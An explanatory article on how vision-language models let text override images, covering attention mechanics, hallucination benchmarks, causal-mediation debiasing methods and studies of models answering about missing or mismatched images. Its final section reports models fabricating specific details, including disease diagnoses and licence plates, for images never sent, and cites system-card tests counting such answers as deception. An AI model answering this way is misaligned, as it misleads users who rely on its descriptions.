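# Spurious text pathways in multimodal models and the interventions that block them

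## How a model combines an image with text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a photograph. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts, inspect medical scans and describe surroundings to those who cannot see them. The answer seems to describe the image, but the model also processes its instructions, the wording of the question, any accompanying documents and the words it has already written. Sometimes that text is enough to produce the answer without the image.

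A text pathway is any route inside the network by which text influences the output. Most are harmless, and a model could not respond to a question without them. A pathway becomes spurious (a shortcut) when it determines what the model claims about the image without the visual evidence the claim needs. The claim may still be true. A model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether a kitchen has a sink will be right about most kitchens, but its answer lacks grounding because it does not depend on what the image shows.

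Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen and asks, "Is there a kettle?" The photograph shows an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a bowl, but no kettle.

### From photograph to image tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The encoder cuts the photograph into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a transformer, a network of stacked layers in which each element of a sequence can draw information from the others. Afterwards, the vector for a patch of oven door also carries some information about the rest of the kitchen.

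These vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, solved this for LLaVA, an early open VLM, with a single matrix multiplication:

H_v = W · Z_v

Here Z_v stands for the encoder's vectors, W for a matrix of learned weights, and H_v for the resulting image tokens. A token is the unit that a language model processes, usually a word or a piece of one. An image token has the same length as the vector for a word, so the language model can handle both the same way. A picture takes up far more tokens than a short question. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), one view of 336 by 336 pixels gives 576 image tokens, from a grid of 24 by 24 patches.

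Newer models refine this design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token. *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains that Qwen3-VL also feeds in image features a second time, using a mechanism called DeepStack to add them to the first three layers of the language model.

The language model receives the image as several hundred vectors, none of which is labeled "oven" or "no kettle". It has to infer from these vectors that the image contains no kettle, while the word "kettle" appears explicitly in the question.

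### Attention and the choice of the next word

The language model turns the question into tokens too, and looks up a vector for each. The image tokens then go into the sequence like any other tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the Qwen2.5-VL models. For the kitchen photograph, the sequence might begin with a few general instructions, continue with the image tokens and end with "Is there a kettle?"

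The sequence passes through the layers of the language model. The vector that represents one token at one layer is its hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition. In the notation of Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + H⁽ˡ⁾ + F⁽ˡ⁾

The new hidden state h⁽ˡ⁾ is the old one plus the output of attention, H⁽ˡ⁾, and the output of a feed-forward network, F⁽ˡ⁾, which transforms each token's vector separately. Because these outputs are added, a researcher can deliberately remove or alter one of them (an intervention) and observe the effect on the answer.

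Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens available to it, and each comparison gives a score. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

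where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

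Now suppose that the score of 2 belongs to the word "kettle", the score of 1 to a patch of countertop and the score of 0 to a patch of oven. The current token then receives most of its new information from the word. Since the weights sum to one, a larger share for text leaves a smaller share for the image. (A large share does not guarantee a large effect on the answer, because that also depends on what the values contain and on what later layers do with them.)

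Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Even small models have hundreds of heads. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 28 layers of 12 heads for Qwen2-VL-2B (336 in total) and 28 layers of 16 heads for Qwen3-VL-2B (448 in total). One head may copy mainly from the image while another copies mainly from the question.

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the words of the question can absorb information from the image only if the image comes first. The answer can draw on both in either order. Liu and colleagues mixed the two orders at random when they trained LLaVA.

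The answer starts at the last position of the input. There the model converts the final hidden state into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Yes" has a logit of 3 and "No" a logit of 2, then "Yes" is about 2.7 times as probable, and anything that adds more than one unit to "No" reverses the preference. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again to pick the next one. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

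p(X_a | X_v, X_instruct) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | X_v, X_instruct,<i, X_a,<i)

X_v is the image, X_instruct,<i is the instructions and questions before token xᵢ, and X_a,<i is the part of the answer before it. The model has access to everything to the right of the bar at once when it predicts each new token. Nothing in the formula requires the model to use the image or shows which input determined the token. Image information can also reach the answer through the hidden states of the question's words, so even an attention head that attends only to text may pass on visual information.

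Some of the newest models use full attention in only some of their layers. *ReLoop-UME* counts six such layers out of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B. The other 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and compresses the earlier sequence into a running summary. Image and text still mix in these layers, but there is no table of softmax weights for a researcher to inspect.

### Text context and the language prior

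Text context is all the text a model conditions on, and it comes in four kinds. The first is system instructions, which the developer usually writes and the user may never see. LLaVA uses those of Vicuna, the text-only model inside it. The second is the question, whose wording can carry assumptions. For example, "What colour is the kettle?" presupposes a kettle, unlike "Is there a kettle?" The third is supplied documents. An estate agent might attach an inventory that lists a kettle, and some science questions in ScienceQA, a benchmark on which Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA, come with a written passage as context. The fourth is the model's own output. Once the model has written "This well-equipped kitchen has", those words condition everything after them in the same way as the user's words do.

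The language prior is what the model expects from its training on text, before it uses the image. It is stored in the weights, so even if a user deletes the inventory or rephrases the question, the prior stays the same from one request to the next unless someone changes the weights.

The two work together, however. The weights determine how probable each next word is given the words before it, so a prior has no effect until some context triggers it. A language model given no image will rate "refrigerator" as likely and "surfboard" as very unlikely after "The kitchen has an oven, a sink and a". The ratings are nearly reversed after "The man on the beach is holding a". The context determines which prior applies, so the model can make a false statement about the image even when the context contains no false sentence.

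*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a video of finger skateboarding, in which the shoes are on someone's fingers. Models answered "yes" when asked "Did you see shoes worn on feet?", which is where shoes are normally worn. Blurring a video step by step raised the probability of the false "yes" and lowered that of the correct "no". This is what one would expect if a model relies more on its prior when the visual evidence is weak, although it was a case study of one example. In the extreme case, called a mirage, the model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied.

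Training on images does not necessarily weaken the prior. GPT-4 wrote the answers in LLaVA's 158,000 training examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspect that long machine-written answers like these introduce details that do not match the image. They point to InstructBLIP, which was trained on shorter instructions from public datasets and invented fewer objects than the other models. The models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

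Models can also invent objects for reasons other than text. Li and colleagues found that 42 to 55 percent of the objects invented by four VLMs were among the ten most common in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. These patterns could come from the language prior, or equally from associations between pictures and words, where an image of a table raises the probability of "chair" without any influence from the context. Separating these cases requires experiments and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others.

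### Object hallucination and how researchers count it

Most of the evidence on spurious pathways comes from object hallucination, in which a model names an object that is not in the image. This covers only a narrow set of errors, but they are easy to check against annotated photographs.

Li and colleagues designed POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" They asked six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The random setting draws the absent objects at random, the popular setting takes the objects most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial setting takes those that most often occur with the objects in the image. The adversarial setting is the hardest, because a model that answers from what kitchens or streets usually contain will be wrong. InstructBLIP's F1 score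 fell from about 89 in the random setting to 78 in the adversarial one. Later versions use three image datasets and 27,000 questions in all, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses the same three settings.

F1, POPE's main score, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that receive a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original study, did this in the popular and adversarial settings. A model with an F1 in the high sixties may therefore not be using the image at all, so the proportion of "yes" answers is worth checking too.

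CHAIR applies to captions instead of yes/no answers. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions, one per mention and one per caption:

C_I = number of hallucinated objects mentioned / number of all objects mentioned

C_S = number of captions with a hallucinated object / number of all captions

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a kitchen as showing an oven, a sink, a refrigerator, a bowl and a toaster, but the kitchen has no toaster. It correctly describes a second photograph as "a cat on a bed". One of the seven objects mentioned is absent from its photograph, so C_I is 1/7, or about 14 percent. One of the two captions mentions an object that isn't in the photograph, so C_S is 1/2, or 50 percent. If the kitchen caption also mentioned a clock that wasn't there, C_I would rise to 2/8, or 25 percent, and C_S would stay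 at 50 percent.

If the caption had falsely mentioned a kettle, neither number would have changed, because CHAIR covers only the 80 object types annotated in COCO, which don't include kettles. It matches synonyms to these types and counts an object as present if either the annotations or the human-written captions include it. Current studies tend to request long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, allows up to 512 tokens per caption. Longer captions offer more chances for error, so C_S values from studies with different limits are hard to compare.

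Researchers also use four parts of a broader test, *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) calls these four parts MME-Hall. Each part has 30 images with two questions per image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The score for each part is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200 per part and 800 overall. Because the questions are paired, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50 points for a part, while random guessing averages 75. The test is small, so a single corrected answer that completes a pair adds five points, and a gain of ten or fifteen on MME-Hall can come from two or three corrected answers.

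### History: language bias before today's models

The problem is older than current VLMs. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task of visual question answering and released a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The systems that followed usually joined an image network to a question network and chose from a fixed list of common answers rather than generating free text.

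The scores of early visual question answering models depended a good deal on the question text. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, collected 263 questions, each asked about at least 25 images. For 56 percent of these questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. In 40 percent of cases, the same model had reached its final answer after half of the question's words.

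In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) traced much of this to the dataset. The people who wrote the questions could see the image, and few asked about a clock unless it showed one. As a result, "yes" was correct for 98 percent of questions that began "Is there a clock", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87 percent. A model that received only the question reached 48 percent accuracy overall, against 60 percent for the best model that also received the image. Goyal and colleagues then built a second version of the dataset, trying to pair each question with two similar images that call for different answers. Without retraining, the best model's accuracy fell to 54 percent on this version.

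*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) went further and rearranged the data so that the common answers differed between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" in the test. The best model's accuracy dropped from 61 to 34 percent. The model also learned expectations from the rearranged data that were wrong for the test, so the 27-point drop doesn't measure how often it had ignored the image. But a model that relied mainly on the image should have lost much less.

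CHAIR comes from a study by Rohrbach and colleagues of a similar weakness in captioning systems. They found a false object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions, depending on the system. To look for causes, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where the fork did not exist, the word-only model ranked "fork" first, while the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the word-only model's predictions. False objects also appeared late, at the sixth word on average in captions of about nine words, and the word "kitchen" often preceded a false "sink". These correlations fit the idea that earlier words prompt later errors, but the picture of a kitchen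 could also have suggested the sink, and the researchers did not test this by removing the word "kitchen".

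## When the influence of text counts as spurious

A VLM cannot answer "Is there a kettle?" unless the word "kettle" affects the answer, so researchers cannot block all influence of text. They must distinguish text that directs the model to something in the image from text that determines the answer by itself.

### Text that directs and text that decides

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, observed text directing how Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B use an image. They showed the models pictures of simple coloured shapes and put the question before the image so that the image tokens could take in information from the question. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the hidden states of a shape's image tokens, whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked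 in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text described shapes without asking about them.

Next they isolated the direction in the hidden states that marks a shape as relevant, and added it to shapes that the question was not about. In a picture with one green shape, adding it to a blue cross made Qwen2.5-VL count two. Edits like this changed about 60 percent of the counting answers that the model had got right, and nearly all of the answers on two other tasks. The question therefore changes how the model represents the image, and the answer depends on that change. This influence is not spurious, because the model still needs the shapes in the picture to answer.

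*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both helpful and spurious influence with the question "What color are the bananas?" The words "what color" helpfully narrow the possible answers to colours, but the word "bananas" spuriously makes "yellow" likely even if the bananas in the picture are green. The same text can also have either kind of influence. If an estate agent's inventory lists a white kettle by the sink, the model may use it to find a white object there in the photograph. But if the model says that the photograph shows a kettle only because the inventory lists one, the influence is spurious, because the model is using the inventory in place of the photograph.

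*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for single cases. A VLM receives a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", first alone and then with a picture. The text suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. A case counts as biased if the model's text-only answer is wrong and the model keeps it after receiving the picture. If the model corrects itself, the case counts as unbiased.

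In the biased cases, the models often had the visual evidence but still gave the answer that the text suggested. Four models confirmed that the right activity or object was present in 64 to 93 percent of these cases. They rejected the false alternative ("Are the women playing volleyball?") in only 16 to 30 percent of them, compared with 53 to 61 percent of unbiased cases. The correct reply is "yes" in the first check and "no" in the second, so a general tendency to say "yes" may explain part of the gap between the two checks.

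### The causal graph

A causal graph makes the distinction more exact. The usual graph for a VLM has four variables: the text T, the image V, their fused representation F, and the output A. Arrows run from T and V to F, from F to A, and directly from T and V to A. Text that directs the model acts through F, while a spurious text pathway is the direct arrow T → A.

F is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. A confounder is a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlated, whether or not either affects the other. In the clock questions that Goyal and colleagues examined, the confounder was the content of the photograph, which affected both the question and the correct answer. These questions were therefore correlated with the answer "yes", even though asking about a clock did not cause one to be in the photograph.

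The do-operator expresses this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where X happens to be x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. If we know the confounder Z, we can often calculate the second quantity by back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Suppose that 10 percent of photographs show a clock. If we assigned clock questions to photographs at random, "yes" would be correct 10 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in the dataset.

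### Direct and indirect effects

The next step is to measure how much of the text's influence uses each route. Write Y(t, v, f) for the score or probability of an answer given text t, image v and fused representation f. An asterisk marks a reference condition in which the input is missing. Niu and colleagues then define three quantities:

Total effect: TE = Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t\*, v\*, F(t\*, v\*))

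Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(t, v\*, F(t\*, v\*)) − Y(t\*, v\*, F(t\*, v\*))

Total indirect effect: TIE = TE − NDE = Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t\*, v\*))

The total effect compares a normal run with one that has no input. The natural direct effect compares the no-input run with one where the model receives only the text and the fused representation stays as it would be without any input. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect gives the total indirect effect.

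Now take the kitchen photograph without a kettle and the question "Is there a kettle?" All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Condition | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| No question and no image | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Question only, with F as if there were no input | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Question and image, with F working normally | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| TE | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| NDE | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| TIE | −0.20 | +0.20 |

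The model wrongly answers "yes", because the photograph lowers the probability of "yes" by less than the question raises it. If we choose the answer with the largest TIE instead, we get "no". This rule can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If another photograph shows a kettle half hidden behind a bowl and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.78, the TIE of "yes" is −0.02, so the rule gives "no" although the model's own answer was correct.

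These definitions come from statistics. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland introduced the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect", and Pearl later replaced "pure" with "natural". In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) explains why the reference condition matters. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug might work only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none, but it does have one if we give the patient aspirin in any case. Pearl calls the second quantity a controlled direct effect. In a VLM, the measured strength of a text shortcut likewise depends on the state in which the researcher holds the fused representation.

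### Counterfactual VQA

Niu and colleagues applied the idea to an older type of question-answering system, which chose from a list of answers. They gave it three branches, one for the question alone, one for the image alone and one for both, and a function that combined the three scores. At test time they calculated the combined score for each answer, recalculated it with the image and joint branches replaced by a constant, and subtracted the second score from the first to get the TIE. The constant is the same for every answer, which is equivalent to a random guess.

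On VQA-CP v2, a version of the rearranged data from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, the method raised the accuracy of one base model, S-MRL, from 38.5 to 55.1 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9 to 90.6 percent. Accuracy rose about two points on questions that needed neither a number nor a yes or no. On VQA v2, the paired dataset that Goyal and colleagues built, S-MRL's overall accuracy fell from 63.1 to 60.9 percent, while another base model's stayed at about 63.5 percent.

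Niu and colleagues take the results on VQA v2 as a sign that the method does not over-correct. But in their supplementary results, the S-MRL version got only 66 percent of yes/no questions right on held-out data with the same answer distribution as the training data, compared with 91 percent on the test set. A method that makes the most common training answers less likely will do well on a test where those answers are rare, even if it makes no better use of the image.

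The TIE also keeps the image's direct effect on the answer. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* that Counterfactual VQA therefore leaves visual shortcuts in place and sometimes names a prominent object when the question asks for a number. Their method corrects for both inputs. With the same base model, it reached 60.3 percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2 overall and 59.1 percent on number questions, where Counterfactual VQA had reached 21.5 percent.

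### CausalMM

Modern VLMs have no separate branches to switch off, so later methods intervene on other things, such as attention. *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents one such attention-based method, CausalMM. In its causal graph, the priors stored in the vision encoder and the language model are confounders because they affect both where the model attends and, by other routes, the output.

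The method needs extra runs for each new token. One replaces the attention maps in the vision encoder with counterfactual ones, and another does the same in the language model. The replacement can be random, uniform or reversed, and in the encoder also shuffled. Random attention worked best. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token, the adjusted logit is

ℓ + γ[(ℓ − ℓ_vision) + (ℓ − ℓ_language)]

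where ℓ is the normal logit, the other two come from the altered runs and γ sets the strength. Suppose that "yes" has a logit of 3 and "no" a logit of 2, and that scrambling the language model's attention changes these to 3.2 and 1. With γ = 1 and only the language term, "yes" becomes 2.8 and "no" becomes 3. The preference flips because "yes" did not depend on what the model had attended to. (These numbers are invented too.)

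Zhou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. On POPE's COCO images, the full method raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 81.7 to 88.1 in the random setting, from 79.2 to 87.3 in the popular setting and from 77.1 to 82.8 in the adversarial setting. These settings differ only in their absent objects, so recall should be about the same in all three, but it ranged from 78 to 88 percent, perhaps because the tuning differed. In the popular setting, accuracy and recall imply that the share of absent objects that received a "yes" rose from about 10 to 14 percent.

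Qwen2-VL's MME score for reading text in images rose from 147.5 to 170, and its counting score rose from 160 to 165. On VLind-Bench, which tests reliance on language priors, the gains on six indicators added up to 143.7 points. Scores for free-form answers, graded by GPT-4o, barely changed, going from 84.7 to 85.0. Zhou and colleagues also report a failure in which the model still answered that a fridge contained strawberry yogurt.

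Back-door adjustment seems to contribute little here. A prior in the weights is the same in every run, so there are no different values to average over. Replacing an attention map also cuts every causal arrow into it, so no confounding remains to adjust for. In practice, the method subtracts one run from another, much like contrastive decoding. Because the language model's attention covers image tokens as well as words, scrambling it does not isolate the effect of text.

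### Treble Counterfactual VLMs

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, use the four-variable graph and try to remove both direct arrows. They estimate three directions in the hidden states from 50 randomly chosen COCO examples:

- For the image, they mask random parts of each picture, average the resulting hidden states and take the difference from the original.
- For text, a GPT model rewrites correct captions to include false details, and they take the difference between the two versions.
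- For the interaction, they compare a black image with no image at all.

In each case they use principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the differences vary most. They then multiply each of the three directions by 0.9 and add them to the hidden states whenever the model runs.

The labels do not match the procedure very well. Li and colleagues call all three quantities natural direct effects. Their formula for text, however, is

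Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t\*, v, F(t\*, v))

The formula lets the fused representation F change with the text, whereas a natural direct effect holds F fixed. It therefore includes the legitimate route through F as well as the shortcut. By definition, the interaction compares a partly informative image with an uninformative one, but neither a black image nor a missing one contains information about a scene.

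The preprint of *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* defines the text difference as the false caption minus the correct one, and the published version reverses it. Both versions add the resulting direction and report the same main results. The preprint's formula, read literally, would push the model towards false captions, but the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so the formulas alone do not show which way the experiments pushed.

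The results on POPE look strong for the two older models and modest for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the image, so we can calculate the share of false "yes" answers from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model and POPE setting | F1, before → after | Absent objects given a "yes" (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 82.3 → 88.9 | 9.7 → 9.1 |
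| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 79.5 → 87.5 | 16.8 → 12.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 76.5 → 82.9 | 24.7 → 23.9 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 81.0 → 89.0 | 22.4 → 12.2 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 77.8 → 84.3 | 30.7 → 23.3 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.2 → 79.2 | 38.3 → 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, random | 81.6 → 83.2 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, popular | 81.1 → 82.1 | 1.4 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adversarial | 80.6 → 81.5 | 2.2 → 4.1 |

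In the adversarial setting, where answering from expectation does the most harm, false "yes" answers barely declined. F1 rose mainly because the models detected more of the objects that were present. Qwen2.5-VL rarely reported absent objects before the intervention, and did so more often after it. The models did become more accurate, but this is not much evidence that the method blocked a text shortcut.

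Li and colleagues also used MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. With 50 examples, LLaVA-1.5's average score rose from 2.06 to 2.82, compared with 2.69 for VCD, an earlier form of contrastive decoding. The score was 2.62 with 75 examples and 2.58 with 100, which Li and colleagues suggest may be due to redundancy or overfitting. But more examples should normally give a better estimate of a stable direction, so the lead over VCD may depend partly on the choice of 50.

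### How well the graph fits a transformer

In Counterfactual VQA, the graph matched the system because the researchers had built a branch for each arrow. A VLM has no component that corresponds to F. Text and image information mix across many layers, and Song and colleagues found that the mixing can begin in the image tokens. Qian and colleagues traced information inside VLMs and distinguished three routes. The direct arrow has no separate component either, since the words of the question pass through the same hidden states as everything else. A coarse graph can still be useful, and Pearl allows one arrow to stand for a process that the graph leaves out. But without a component for F, "holding F fixed" has no single meaning, so each method needs a substitute.

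Researchers also assume the causal graph rather than discover it, and their assumptions differ. Vosoughi and colleagues treat the true answer as a cause of both the image and the question, and the experience of the people who wrote the questions as a hidden confounder. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the confounder is a set of beliefs about objects. In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the context of the scene as the confounder, such as a green field that makes a frisbee likely. They state that their image edits must leave this context almost unchanged, and expect this to hold because the edits are small. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) treats attention as a mediator between input and output, and the Fox method treats individual attention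 heads as mediators.

Better benchmark scores can't show which graph is right. When Niu and colleagues repeated their experiment without the direct arrow from image to answer, the score with S-MRL fell from 55.1 to 54.5 percent. With another base model, both graphs scored 53.6 percent. They rightly present this as a sign that the method is general, but it also means that the test could not detect whether the arrow belonged there.

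The reference condition is another problem. Most VLMs see few black or missing images in training, so their behaviour in these runs may not show what the text contributes in a normal run. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on general-knowledge and science questions without any image. LLaVA did consistently worse on exactly the same text, so removing the image does not restore the original language model. Niu and colleagues avoided empty inputs by using their constant, which they defend as a cautious assumption because someone who knows nothing would guess evenly. When they replaced the even guess with the distribution of answers in the training data, accuracy with S-MRL dropped from 55.1 to 38.1 percent, slightly below the unmodified model.

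Another approach keeps the image informative but makes it contradict the text, for instance by showing green bananas. Fang and colleagues caution that such studies assume a VLM handles unnatural combinations the same way as ordinary ones, which nobody has verified.

Finally, the TIE may not reveal a shortcut that happens to give the correct answer. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 from the question "Is there a sink?" alone, and 0.92 when it is also given a photograph of a kitchen with a sink (invented figures again). The answer is correct, but the TIE of only 0.02 could mean either that the model did not use the photograph or that the photograph confirmed an answer that was already nearly certain. Testing a similar kitchen without a sink would help distinguish the two. If "yes" stays near 0.90, the first answer was not grounded either. Fang and colleagues' test cannot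 find such cases because it starts from text-only answers that are wrong.

*SurgCheck* (2026) looked for linguistic shortcuts in questions about surgical images by testing a fine-tuned VLM without the images. Questions about the surgeon's action or its target were susceptible to these shortcuts. On two kinds of question that required spatial or compositional reasoning, the model scored an F1 of only 11.1 and 6.4 without the image. With the image, and with wording that gave fewer hints, it scored 20.3 and 16.5.

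## Answers given without the image or against it

One way to isolate the influence of text is to remove the image. If a user asks "Is there a kettle?" and the photograph fails to upload, anything the model reports about the kitchen comes from the text context and the weights. A grounded model would reply that it has no photograph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models usually described one anyway. They call this failure, in which a model treats a nonexistent input as evidence, a mirage, to distinguish it from a hallucination, which adds a false detail to an input that exists. The answer may still be correct, so accuracy alone does not expose a mirage.

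### Questions about images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions to models without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged more than 60 percent for every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

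Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a crowd count of 98. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with matching anatomical details.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected mirage rates. An instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", a kind common in evaluations, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100 percent. Mirages were rarer in the companies' chat apps than in their APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a model. But when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1" in the apps, the rates there became similar to those in the APIs, so a short text claiming that an image existed was apparently enough to raise them.

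The rates are somewhat imprecise. GPT-5 checked only whether a response acknowledged that the image was missing, so a general textbook answer that described no image would also count as a mirage. With ten questions per category, one answer shifts a category's rate by ten points. But these problems probably don't account for averages above 60 percent.

In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, with nothing attached. "Normal" was one of the most common diagnoses, but diseases combined outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanomas. The researchers told the model there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may itself have suggested disease. But a patient whose upload failed might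 well write something similar.

### Deleted and mismatched images in other tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test. OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often a model answered anyway, which it counts as deception. The rate was 87 percent for o3 and 9 percent for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks, including questions whose images OpenAI had removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

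Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) splits the test by how strictly the prompt prescribes the form of the answer:

| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains part of the increase by prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. This fits the 35-point gap between the two rates for GPT-5.2. It does not explain why GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when it was free to explain itself. (The 9 percent for gpt-5-thinking may not be comparable with these figures, because OpenAI did not report the two kinds of prompt separately in the earlier test.)

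GPT-5 also had a mirage rate above 60 percent on Phantom-0, so the training may not have carried over fully to other kinds of missing image, though the two tests used different settings and judges. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs", a category that includes more than images.

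A wrong image can be harder to detect than a missing one. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions from ten areas. Each question came with its own image, a different image from the same area, an image from another area, or a black image. The models answered without valid evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 percent of all cases, where 75 percent is the maximum because a quarter of the cases had the correct image. Among the invalid inputs alone, the rates were 76 to 100 percent.

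*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful judge on a similar test. The judge received a caption of the image the model was given, and did not count a response as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or accurately described the wrong image. Ten unmodified models still had mirage rates of 45 to 88 percent. Wrong images from the same area were the hardest to judge. In an audit, two people disagreed about 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with a blank image.

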